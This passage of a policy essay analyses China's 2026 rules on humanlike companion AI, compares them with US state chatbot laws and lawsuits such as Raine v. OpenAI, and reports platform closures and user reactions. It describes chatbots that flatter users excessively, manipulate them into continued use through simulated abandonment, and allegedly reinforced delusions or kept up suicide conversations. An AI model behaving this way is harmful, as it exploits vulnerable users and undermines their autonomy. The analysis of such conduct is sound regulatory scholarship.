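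*Raine v. OpenAI* may provide more of an answer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over ChatGPT, alleging defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, without any effective intervention. They also allege that OpenAI's rules once required the model to end such conversations, but that from May 2024 it continued them. OpenAI replies that Adam got around its safeguards, broke its terms of use and had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. In July 2026 the case was still in pre-trial proceedings, and the parties disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, what OpenAI owes to young users and what caused Adam's death.

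Both of these cases involve teenagers and suicide, so even a clear win for the Raines would show little about whether a dependent adult could win. The California lawsuit over the 56-year-old man whose paranoid delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced is more relevant, because he was an adult and the alleged danger is close to sycophancy. But that case also involves two deaths. An adult whose only complaint is that a chatbot made them dependent would have trouble showing the kind of injury that product liability law normally compensates.

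### Whether American state laws protect adults from dependence

Several states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. The table compares four of them on this question, using Xin and colleagues for California and New York and Just Security for Washington and Oregon.

| Law | In force from | Main protection for adults | Does it forbid making adults dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York General Business Law, Article 47 | November 2025 | A notice that they are talking to AI, at the start and at least every three hours; a protocol for suicide and self-harm | No |
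| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person could be misled; a protocol for suicide and self-harm | No |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Safeguards against acute harms such as suicide and self-harm | No; rules on manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, protect only minors |

New York's three-hour notice is the closest of these to China's Article 18, and it applies even to adults who show no sign of dependence. The notice may interrupt a long session, but the company can still train the chatbot to make people want another session. California's law requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors.

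California came close to adopting a broader rule. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users of any age unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the service more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, so the law deals mostly with disclosure, suicide and minors.

California's law does, however, provide more generous compensation than the Measures. Anyone who suffers an actual injury because a company broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. So a Californian can sue over a missing notice that caused an injury, but can't use SB 243 to sue a company that complied with the law, even if its chatbot made them dependent. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the companion law.

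Just Security says that American law has no dedicated statute for adults that resembles China's blanket rule against inducing dependency. This is true of all four laws in the table, and Duball says the other recent state laws deal with disclosure and user safety. "Blanket" overstates the Chinese rule, though, because item 5 probably requires damage to relationships and Article 10 forbids only certain goals.

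The word "dedicated" also matters, because general consumer protection laws cover adults too. Garcia sued partly under Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and the Raines under California's unfair competition law. A state attorney general could try the same approach against a companion chatbot that pretends to be heartbroken so that an adult will renew a subscription, without proving that the adult was dependent.

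## How the rules are enforced and how companies complied

The Measures give users no right to compensation, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the CAC, its provincial offices and the app stores. These bodies can keep a companion app off the market, but their routine checks mostly cover paperwork, which doesn't have to address emotional dependence.

### Assessments, filings and app stores

A provider assesses the safety of its own service and sends the report to the CAC's office in its province. According to Article 22, in the Japanese translation, it must do this when:

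- it launches a covered service or adds covered features
- new technology changes the service in a major way
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- there is a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest

The CAC can add other triggers, and a provincial office can order an assessment whenever it sees a need. Every new companion app has to file a report regardless of size, so the user thresholds matter mostly for apps that grow after launch or were already running in July 2026. Under a literal reading of the rules, an older app with 60,000 monthly users and half a million registered ones doesn't have to file a report until it grows or changes, or a regulator requires one.

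Article 23 lists eight things to assess: safety measures, training data, the handling of users in extreme situations, user numbers with their ages and length of use, protection of minors and older people, complaints, the correction of serious problems found earlier, and anything else that deserves attention. Dependence, catering and manipulation aren't on the list. Just Security expects assessments to cover dependence only indirectly, through length of use and the general review of safety measures.

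Length of use is a poor substitute for a direct measure of dependence, especially if the provider reports only an average, which can hide a small group of very heavy users. A provincial office could still ask about dependence. The subject arguably belongs under safety measures, because Article 10 counts warning of excessive dependence among the safety capabilities a provider must have. The last item on the list is also open-ended.

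The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year. If a provider hasn't carried out an assessment properly, the office must order a new one and may inspect the company on site. Providers also have to register their algorithms under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and the CAC checks those filings annually. Article 9 requires providers to have their own system for auditing algorithms, which would be the natural place to check whether an algorithm is rewarded for prolonging chats. But Article 23 doesn't specifically require the results of that audit, so an inspector who wanted them would have to rely on Article 29's general duty to cooperate with inspections.

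App stores provide a second check. Before listing a companion app, a store must verify the app's safety assessment and filings, and it must refuse, label, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Phone apps will find this check hard to avoid, but store employees will only confirm that the documents exist, without testing whether the characters flatter people.

### Summonses and fines

When regulators find a fairly serious risk or an incident occurs, they can summon the provider's legal representative or the person in charge and require changes. If a provider itself discovers a major risk, it must restrict functions or stop serving users, and keep records of what it did.

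Regulators penalize violations under other laws where those laws apply. Otherwise, under Article 30, they first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. They can also make the provider suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangered people's lives or health and caused harm.

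A provider whose chatbot caters excessively to users could avoid a fine by obeying the correction order, unless regulators consider the case serious. Even the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan is tiny for a large company. MiniMax's consumer business, which includes products other than companions, took in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, or about 200,000 yuan every three hours. Companies risk far larger fines for misusing users' data than for making users dependent, because the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

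Losing access to the market is a much bigger threat than a fine. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) describes the case of EchoMe, a companion app from Hangzhou whose characters the newspaper had found making sexual suggestions. In May the district internet office had the app taken down for correction. It was still down on 21 July, and two months without new downloads probably cost the company more than any fine under Article 30.

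### Two reminders, and a duty the CAC dropped

The two reminders in Article 18, which some English accounts merge, require a provider to know different things about its users. The December draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence.

| Duty | Whom it covers | What triggers it | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to watch the time (Article 18) | Every user | Every two hours of continuous use | How long the user has been chatting |
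| Prominent notice that the content comes from AI (Article 18) | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction | The provider finds those signs | Something about the user's state of mind |
| Assessment of emotions and dependence (draft only) | Every user | Nothing in particular | Each user's emotions and degree of dependence |

The two-hour reminder needs only a timer, but the Measures don't specify how long a break must be to reset it. Somebody who chats for 100 minutes at a time, five times a day, would never see the reminder if those breaks reset the timer, despite spending more than eight hours in the app.

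To show the dependence notice, a provider has to make a judgement about the user, but the notice then tells the user that they are talking to a machine, which they almost certainly know. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, thinks the notice suits people who begin to confuse a virtual bond with a real one, and suggests the wording "This is a machine, not a real person". That may help someone who is confused. But Yao Rong, the education professor, tells 钟 that children who keep using these services may gradually stop caring whether the other party is a machine and care more about getting a response. An adult who is dependent on a chatbot may well feel the same way. A notice that they had chatted for 40 hours that week, or hadn't mentioned a friend in a month, would at least give them new information.

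The final rules omit the draft's assessment duty, so a provider has to act only on "finding" signs of dependence, and a company that doesn't look for them has less to do. Articles 10 and 13 still require providers to be able to warn of dependence and to identify safety risks to users, but neither sets a standard for how thoroughly they must check.

### What a technical standard could settle

Law professor Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest part of applying the rules is the unclear threshold for intervention. There is no numerical standard for what counts as inducing addiction or for when a user's emotions require a response.

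A technical standard could supply some of these numbers, but it would help much more with some clauses than with others.

| Clause | What a standard could fix | What would remain a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour reminder | The break that restarts the timer | Almost nothing |
| Letting users leave | Phrases that count as asking to leave | Whether one last friendly message is an obstacle |
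| Dependence notice | A questionnaire, a cut-off score and a minimum accuracy for detectors | How much reliance on a chatbot is too much |
| Excessive catering | A test of how often a chatbot sides with whoever is talking | How often is too often |
| Unreasonable decisions | Perhaps a level of spending that prompts a review | Whether the decision was unreasonable for that person |
| Damage to real relationships | Very little | Whether a relationship suffered, and how much |

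A standards committee could also put a number in the last column, but that would be a moral choice. For example, a rule that a companion chatbot may side with the user in at most 60% of quarrels would be easy to test, but someone would still have to justify the 60% limit.

China has often used technical standards to fill in vague AI rules. Singer and Sheehan write that the 2023 regulation on generative AI required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but did not specify how to test for this. Several months later TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out exactly how to test training data and outputs for illegal content. For the later rules on labelling AI-generated content, the standard took effect on the same day as the rules, 1 September 2025.

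TC260 had called for submissions by February 2026 for a standard to accompany the Measures. But supporting standards were still to come in July, as Fan Kefeng noted in 郭's report. It is unclear whether TC260 has published one since.

Singer and Sheehan summarise an early test for deciding which conversations the rules cover, proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotion, the result affects its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". The first two may be hard to check, because a language model can respond to someone's mood without a separate part that recognises emotions. Regulators would still need another standard for deciding when a user is too dependent.

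Singer and Sheehan warn that this approach, if done badly, could combine vague regulations with overly prescriptive compliance demands. For companion apps, this would most likely mean a standard full of easily counted requirements, such as pop-ups and banned words, which a provider could meet without making its chatbot less manipulative.

### How accurate a dependence detector would have to be

Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 5% are dependent, and its provider builds a detector to find them. The detector flags 80% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the others (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for a psychological screening tool.

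| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 70% of the people the detector flags are not dependent. It wrongly flags only a tenth of the users who aren't dependent, but they outnumber dependent users 19 to 1. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 9,500, and about 81% of the flagged users would then be dependent. If only 1% of users were dependent, the original detector would flag 8,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly.

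The harm these mistakes cause depends on what the provider does next. Article 18 requires only a notice, and showing 95,000 people an unnecessary pop-up is a minor drawback if it also reaches 40,000 people who might need one. Locking those 95,000 people out or phoning their relatives would be much worse. The Measures sensibly reserve calls to guardians and emergency contacts for dangers to life and health and for major losses of property.

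A flag would also be weak evidence that a particular user is dependent, which a regulator may have to prove under item 5 of Article 8. The same detector could be much more useful for measuring a whole service. If its error rates are known, a regulator can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. Suppose the provider updates the chatbot and the flagged share rises from 13.5% to 17%. The formula then gives a true share of 10%, so dependence has doubled even though the flagged share rose by only 3.5 percentage points. The calculation works only if the update hasn't changed the detector's error rates, which the provider would have to check on a sample of users.

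Measuring those error rates requires knowing who is really dependent, which is again Zhang Linghan's problem. The share of users who count as dependent on a questionnaire might be 20% with a low cut-off and 1% with a high one. Without a standard, the provider chooses both the cut-off and the detector, and it has good reasons to prefer a detector that rarely flags anyone, because fewer flags mean fewer interruptions and less evidence that the company knew about a problem.

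### The privacy cost

The provider would have to run this detector on all one million users to find the 50,000 who are dependent. Session length is the least intrusive measure but a poor guide to emotional reliance. A better detector would probably analyze the conversations, in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and sex lives.

Companion apps also increasingly know their dependent users' identities. Article 12 requires providers to collect users' ages and details of a guardian or emergency contact. 钟 found that the apps EVE and MoMood ask anyone who claims to be an adult for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. A list of dependent users linked to real names would be valuable to blackmailers. The provider could use it to decide whom to warn, but its sales team could also use it to choose whom to offer purchases such as a virtual necklace.

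The Measures limit such monitoring only in general terms, by requiring providers to protect privacy while identifying risks. Because a detector is a model, Article 16's consent rule for training on sensitive personal information may also make a good one harder to build. If the training data comes only from users who consent, the detector may work worst on the people who are most secretive about their use. Running the detector on the user's phone and sending the provider only totals would remove much of the privacy risk, but the Measures don't mention this option.

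### What Yuanbao, Qianwen and Doubao withdrew

The most visible response to the Measures came from three general assistants, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qianwen (also known as Qwen) and ByteDance's Doubao, which all closed their agent features within about two weeks. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' notices with press reports.

| App | Date | What closed | What happened to users' conversations |
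|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 30 June | The agent feature under "AI Applications" | No longer displayed after closure; users were told to copy them beforehand |
| Qianwen | 10 and 15 July | Humanlike and user-created agents, then agent functions more broadly | Access ended with each closure; users were told to copy or export them beforehand |
| Doubao | 15 July | The agent feature | Users could view and save them until 15 October |

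Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, presents Qianwen's two dates as two stages of one plan, but Yuan and colleagues think the company may have revised its schedule. The closures happened gradually. Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) found that on the afternoon of 15 July people could still open recommended agents in Doubao and Qianwen, but could no longer create one in Doubao. By the evening, Doubao's agent tab had gone.

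Doubao announced its closure on 3 July, which gave users 12 days' notice. Article 20 requires providers to give advance notice before ending a service but sets no minimum period. Doubao also kept conversations available for three extra months, which the article doesn't require.

Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. According to Yuan and colleagues, people could create new agents there, but the notice did not promise to move an existing companion or its history, so a user with two years of conversations would have had to rebuild the character from saved text.

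Just Security cites Chinese reports that Maoxiang already had its own review and anti-addiction system, but notes that its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification. Users could enter minor mode by saying they were minors, and otherwise it was optional. The mode limited them to four characters, all tutors or homework helpers.

### What the specialist apps changed

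Companion apps couldn't drop their main product, so they adjusted it. The changes that journalists and researchers recorded around July were mostly about age, identity and sexual content:

- Xingye, MiniMax's app, required guardians' details in minor mode, offered fewer characters there and closed it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.
- Zhumengdao introduced real-name checks for adults. It also announced a review of existing content, clearer AI labels and better handling of complaints.
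- MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May. By mid-July it limited minors to practising English or talking through their feelings with what it classed as educational agents.
- Maoxiang showed the two-hour reminder and blocked some interactions in minor mode.

Compliance was uneven. Southern Metropolis Daily's reporters returned to another app, 喵呜小手机, on 15 July and found new identity checks but the same sexualised characters, including one presented as a minor. Just Security warns that users of the big platforms may move to small apps that delay compliance, which would leave regulators looking for harm after it has happened. This seems reasonable, since the big platforms had the most to lose from breaking the rules.

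Of the changes on this list, only the two-hour reminder has much to do with adult dependence, and none concerns flattery. Zhu Keli, the head of an economic research institute, told Beijing News that platforms must now redesign how their chatbots interact, with less one-sided emotional catering and more reminders of real social life. Platforms may have already started, since a reporter testing an app for an afternoon wouldn't notice a change in its training. One user told China Newsweek that her "gentle older sister" character had turned colder in April and started refusing to hug her because she was too young. She suspected the platform was already tightening its rules. If so, the refusal suggests the platform was worried about intimacy with minors rather than excessive catering.

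Companies also changed how they describe their products. On 30 June the robot maker UBTech launched a line of lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. It told Southern Metropolis Daily that the robots are for adults, comply with the Measures, and offer companionship but are "not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner". This description goes further than the Measures require for adults, though buyers will decide for themselves how they see the robots.

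### Why the big platforms closed their agents

The Measures did not require these closures. They allow custom agents for adults, and Maoxiang and Xingye continued to offer them. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told 科技日报 that the rules set limits on such agents without slowing their development. He expected platforms to review agents before publication and test them for safety. However, Article 14 bans virtual partners for minors, so a company that didn't reliably know the ages of its assistant's users couldn't safely offer romantic characters. It had to either verify everyone's age or remove the characters.

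Several commentators think that the cost of reviewing agents explains the closures. Zhang Linghan says that platforms feared mixed use, in which an agent built as a tool acquires an emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion. With so many agents to check, it was safer to remove access to them. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, emphasises liability. Doubao and Qianwen are far above the thresholds for a safety assessment, and platforms are responsible for every character users create. Shanghai's internet office had already removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules, which Tian takes as evidence that platforms can't review their own agents adequately. For companies moving towards paid productivity tools, separating the risky agents from the main app was the cheapest solution.

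The companies said little about the law. Stanciuc reports that Doubao's notice to users blamed "product function adjustments" for the closure. This could be a euphemism, but the explanation is plausible given the poor economics of companion chat. Yuan and colleagues rightly warn that timing alone doesn't prove that the Measures caused the closures.

Still, the Measures very probably determined the timing, since three competitors are unlikely to have independently lost interest in agents in the two weeks before the deadline. ByteDance's referral of users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, fits the review-cost explanation. Maoxiang would have had to close too if the law had forbidden custom agents, and ByteDance would have had no reason to send users there if it had simply wanted to drop an unprofitable feature. The referral is weaker evidence about Alibaba and Tencent, whose notices don't seem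 to have directed users to a similar alternative.

### Campaigns and penalties since July

The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on a list of problems for a few months. It has run two relevant campaigns since the Measures took effect.

On 20 July it publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted, among other things, AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. The second was to check whether minor modes work and whether they contain addictive features, such as prompts to send paid gifts. The check for addictive features is the closest either campaign comes to addressing engagement optimisation, but it covers only minor modes.

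The other campaign targeted the misuse of AI in general. In a notice of 2 September 2026, the CAC reported that the campaign's second phase had removed more than 5.61 million items of content and dealt with 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. The notice gives seven groups of typical cases. Six are about social media accounts that posted content such as fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons. The seventh is about AI products, including several whose agents had pornography or other content harmful to minors in their cover images, profiles and conversations. The CAC said those refusing to correct the problem would face penalties such as warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

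None of the seven groups involves excessive catering, emotional manipulation or a dependent adult, and the notice doesn't mention the Measures. Regulators seem to have published no penalties on any of these grounds since then. Their published actions against companion apps were for sexual content and harm to minors. Regulators may have raised the other grounds privately, since a summons or correction order doesn't have to be made public.

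Rules against sexual content are much easier to enforce than rules against emotional dependence. An inspector can find sexual content in an afternoon and prove it with a screenshot, and item 1 of Article 8 forbids generating it whether or not it harms anyone. Proving that a chatbot made an adult dependent and damaged her marriage would require months of her chat records and her cooperation. The campaigns also report their success as the number of items removed and accounts dealt with, which doesn't include action against chatbots that flatter users too much.

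The CAC may still enforce the clauses on catering and dependence. The Measures have been in force for less than five months, so the first annual review of safety assessments may not have finished, and a regulator might reasonably wait for a standard before penalising anyone under such vague terms. Meanwhile, a provincial office could order the provider of a large companion app to carry out a new assessment that includes the share of adult users who say they have tried and failed to cut down.

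## Whether adults who consent should be protected

Adults who lost AI companions in July 2026 had often built them themselves, and many wanted to continue using them. Several told China Newsweek that they had always known they were talking to AI. Regulators who protect such people from a service they chose have to explain why those users' consent isn't enough.

### The argument for protection

Chen Zihan, an associate professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, defended the Measures in 法治日报 in November 2026. Chen said that Chinese law first governed the components of AI, such as data and algorithms, then the content AI produces, and now, with the Measures, the relationship between a person and a machine.

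Chen sees several dangers in that relationship. Users may turn to a machine for needs that other people used to meet, and gradually lose the motivation and ability to run their own lives. A platform can steer them more effectively through pleasant conversation than by force, because they feel free throughout. People who no longer deal with anyone who disagrees with them may lose the ability to negotiate and act together in public.

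As an argument for protecting consenting adults, this has four premises:

1. Prolonged catering can weaken a person's capacity to choose.
2. Consent given with weakened capacity doesn't settle whether the law may intervene.
3. The provider is best placed to prevent the harm, and profits from it.
4. The means the law has chosen are proportionate.

If all four are true, the state may impose duties on a provider even when its users object. But Chen argues that the law should mainly prompt adults, empower them and ensure they can leave, and should not force them to do so.

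### Whether catering weakens the capacity to choose

There is little direct evidence for the first premise. The trials of chatbots measured loneliness, attachment and dependence, but not how well people make decisions about their own lives. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that some participants wanted a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Such people may no longer be choosing what is good for them.

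Critics of regulation emphasise this gap. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) warned that American states were legislating without a real understanding of the benefits and harms. According to Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an anti-addiction clause in California's bill because it saw too little evidence that chatbot addiction called for government intervention.

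Some users say that their AI companions helped them. A woman whom China Newsweek calls Cheng Lu grew up believing that she had to excel to deserve love. Her companion told her that she deserved it without doing anything, which sounds like a clear case of catering. She says that this unconditional acceptance made her less sensitive about her real relationships. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming who talked for more than five hours a day to an agent based on Scaramouche, a video game character. She credits the agent with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

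Someone whose judgement had suffered might say what Cheng and Li say, but so might any satisfied customer, so this is no reason to dismiss them. The better reply is that the premise claims only that catering *can* weaken people. Weak evidence of a serious harm is enough to justify a minor precaution, such as a reminder that users can ignore, but not to justify taking away something they value.

### Whether consent settles the matter

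Li Linlin, another 24-year-old, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she says in Fu (2026), *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. Her comparison is close to the liberal objection to paternalism in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds, and that society may coerce them only to prevent harm to others. Adults may stay with a vain partner or pay a fortune-teller who says what they want to hear, so it is hard to see why they may not have a devoted chatbot.

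Chen Zihan replies that a choice can be voluntary without being autonomous, because autonomy also requires sound capacities behind the choice. Mill similarly thought it right to seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn him, because the man didn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. It permits a warning or a brief delay, but once the man knows about the danger, he may cross. Chen's recommendations for adults fit soft paternalism quite well.

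Consent can also become outdated as a chatbot changes. A woman who agreed two years ago to chat with a friendly character did not agree to use a system that has since learned which goodbye messages keep her awake. Chen argues that manipulation makes consent illegitimate even when it appears informed.

The argument that dependence weakens a user's capacity to consent could easily become circular. If wanting the companion counts as evidence of weakened capacity, no user could ever prove that theirs is sound, and protesting would only count against them. A regulator therefore needs separate evidence, such as a user's failed attempts to cut down or records showing that the provider pressured the user. Under China's Civil Code, adults have limited legal capacity only if they can't fully understand their own conduct, and a court must declare this, so someone who depends on a chatbot can still sign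 a mortgage. Dependence may reduce a person's autonomy, but it falls far short of legal incapacity and justifies only much weaker interventions.

One woman in Sixth Tone's report is a particularly hard case. In November 2025 she built a Doubao agent modelled on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice and details of how he talked. By the time Doubao closed its agents, she and the agent had exchanged over 35,000 messages, or at least 135 a day. The reporters write that her chatting became an addiction (their word, not a quotation from her) and made her cling to the past. The agent was more attentive than her ex had been, and she began to value it above her memories of him.

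After the closure, she joined a rights-protection group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version of him on a third platform, but it never felt the same. She said she would be "very willing to pay" if Doubao brought the feature back.

Her wish to have the agent back is little evidence of dependence, because people want back both what they love and what they depend on. A failed attempt to stop before July would be stronger evidence. If she had made one, soft paternalism would support helping her stop. It wouldn't support taking Scaramouche away from Li, who gives no sign of having wanted to stop.

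The liberal objection is also much stronger against some clauses than others. Few users would ask for a companion that tricks them out of their savings, so a ban on manipulation takes away almost nothing they want, and consent is a poor defence for a provider that breaks it. But many users do ask for affection and praise, which a ban on excessive catering may deny them, so consent is a fairly good defence for a provider that flatters users at their request.

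### The provider's position and the state's interests

The third premise is mostly a matter of fact, and it is largely true. The provider trains the chatbot, can analyse conversations across all its users and collects the revenue. Chen bases the provider's duties on the principle that whoever controls a risk and benefits from it should be responsible for it. Xue Jun, the Peking University law professor, also told 每经网 that the provider should bear the main responsibility for preventing and monitoring risks, although users have a duty to use the service properly.

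The more serious worry is that a provider required to guide users' emotional boundaries will follow the government's idea of a healthy relationship, and the government has interests of its own. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that any app gets banned if it makes women too engaged "to give birth in real life". Fu reports that many Chinese people suspect the government's wish for more births is one factor behind the rules. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, instead sees them as part of a tradition of paternalistic regulation that tries to prevent problems.

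The evidence for the theory that the rules are meant to raise the birth rate is weak. The Measures leave virtual partners lawful for adults, which a government trying to push single women into marriage would be unlikely to do. They also encourage companionship for the elderly.

Chen defends the rules partly on the grounds of the user's autonomy, but also values real relationships as the basis of family ethics and social trust, and mentions the state's task of developing the abilities of future citizens. These are society's interests, and they can conflict with the user's. Suppose a woman of 35 with sound judgement prefers her chatbot to marriage. The state would have no reason to interfere with her on grounds of autonomy, but it might on grounds of family ethics.

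Item 5 of Article 8 doesn't separate these two justifications. It probably requires damage to real relationships, but not to the user's capacity to choose. A regulator who respected adults' choices could apply the item only where the provider had made it hard for the user to choose differently. The text doesn't require this restraint, so it would help if regulators published their reasons for each penalty.

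### What users said on RedNote

The fullest evidence of what users thought comes from Yuan and colleagues, who studied discussions on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, between 10 April and 10 August 2026. They ran 55 searches, each combining a term for the closures or the new rules with a term for AI companionship, and kept 4,035 posts with images. They then used a language model to pick out 1,556 that seemed relevant. The model's labels matched the researchers' for 94.5% of a test sample of 200 posts.

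The researchers then drew a random sample of 120 posts, spread across the period and varied in length and number of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 had disappeared. They analysed the remaining 89 posts by hand, together with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They paraphrased everything they cited to protect users' privacy.

Many users tried to keep their companions by saving the records, moving the companions to another app or rebuilding the characters with other tools. One user could still talk naturally with a companion after moving it, and it remembered details of their past. Another found that their companion's manner had changed, and compared the experience to losing a lover for a second time. Users considered it the same companion if it could draw on their shared history and still behaved in a familiar way. A complete archive didn't guarantee either. Running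 a model locally gave people more control, but it took skill and equipment, and one user who was advised to do this replied that they had no computer.

Users disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the regulation, and one compared the platforms to exam candidates who get too little time and then take the blame for failing. Others suspected that the companies wanted to drop an unprofitable service or push people towards paid products. One post argued that if the rules had caused Doubao's closure, more permissive companion apps should face restrictions too. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant for role-play. The researchers rightly treat this as evidence of what users believed, not of why the companies acted.

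Users thought it disproportionate to treat adults like minors and long-term users like casual ones. But they didn't reject regulation itself. Some would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges to keep an existing companion, and others proposed time reminders and stronger protection for children. One user pointed out that people may turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing the AI can leave them with even less.

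The discussions are also slight evidence against Chen's fear that companion users will lose the ability to act together. Users formed support groups, shared export tools and helped strangers sort their chat histories. They also debated in public what they owed each other. When some Doubao users called for negative reviews of Maoxiang to put pressure on ByteDance, others objected that this would hurt people attached to characters there.

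People who post on social media are probably more outgoing than those who don't, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The search terms included "AI agent revival" and "opposition to AI-agent removal", but nothing about relief or giving up a habit, so people who were glad to be free of an agent would have been harder to find. Of the 34 sampled posts published after the closures, 14 had disappeared, about twice the rate for earlier posts, which leaves less evidence of how people adapted. The study can't show how common any opinion was, or whether a particular user was dependent.

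### Whether the July closures were proportionate

For adults, the reminders in Article 18 and the right to leave in Article 19 are as mild as Chen recommends. Articles 8 and 10 go further, but they restrict providers, and an adult who loves a chatbot does not break the law. As the rules are written, the fourth premise is therefore fairly strong.

Many adults lost services that the law allowed, partly because the big platforms wouldn't risk breaking vague rules. Li Ziyi, a user in the China Newsweek report, complained that companies removed every agent without distinguishing adults from minors or good content from bad.

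The companies could have acted differently. One specialist companion company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it planned no major changes to its business and would just tighten compliance (*AI情感陪伴新规施行在即*, 2026). But Li Di, the founder of the AI company Nextie, told China Newsweek that starting too strictly and then relaxing to a reasonable level would help the industry agree on how it should behave.

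That would be reasonable if the losses were reversible, but a user can't get back a companion whose data the platform has deleted. China Newsweek also spoke to a woman it calls Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend died in a road accident in late June. She gave an agent his cloned voice and their shared memories, and four days after finishing it, she received the closure notice. She felt she had lost him again. The Measures permit such an agent for an adult, so closing it did not fulfil any legal requirement that protected her.

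When vague rules lead companies to remove whatever seems risky, the authorities share the responsibility, because that reaction is predictable. The Measures let users who want to leave insist that the service stop promptly, but give those who want to stay only advance notice of a closure, with no minimum period. Closing an agent also doesn't give its user anyone else to talk to. Phoebe Zhang (2026), a journalist who has used AI lovers herself, argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also explore how to support people who seek comfort from chatbots.

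### American procedure and Chinese values

Xin Yanyan attributes the differences between Chinese and American rules to their assumptions about people. On Xin's account, the laws of New York and California treat AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational individual who decides how close to get to it. They protect users through procedure, by telling them that they are talking to AI and stepping in at extremes such as suicide. China's rules instead treat users as vulnerable members of families and communities, and require companies to build social values into the design.

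Xin's contrast fits some provisions well. When a user threatens suicide, the American laws rely on a referral to a crisis service, while the Measures also involve a guardian or emergency contact, even if the user is an adult. This gives the user's real relationships a direct role in the law. It may also discourage some people from confiding in a chatbot, especially those who turned to it to keep their problems private from people they know.

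The contrast is weaker for other provisions. Xin compared the American laws with the December draft, which was more protective than the final Measures. Much of what remains for adults is also procedural, such as the timed reminders that China and New York both require.

The American laws are also a poor guide to what Americans believe about human nature. California's bill originally required independent audits. The state's chamber of commerce and two technology industry groups opposed these because they said audits would raise costs without necessarily reducing risk. A legislative committee's analysis still supported the audits in July 2025, but the final law left them out. Xin notes that American courts have protected both computer code and platforms' editorial choices as speech, which makes it harder to regulate how a chatbot works. Lobbying and constitutional law therefore seem to explain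 part of the difference.

Concern for relationships also exists outside China. In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, Huntington looks to American family law for guidance on AI companions and warns that, although they can reduce loneliness, they can also undermine human relationships.

Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, go further and question whether the law should assume a rational user at all. They argue that companion apps gradually wear down people's ability to decide for themselves, so a single disclosure can't protect them. They recommend ongoing protection, including "protective friction", which presumably means small obstacles that make people pause. Such obstacles are compatible with liberalism if users can get past them, but not if the company or the state decides when users are rational enough to continue.

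Neither system has yet been shown to work better. Just Security observes that the American approach may miss deeper harm until somebody is hurt and a family sues, while the Chinese one can push platforms into hasty decisions that take away services users rely on. Xin also accepts that people's values differ and that China still has to find a balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy.

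### Milder means

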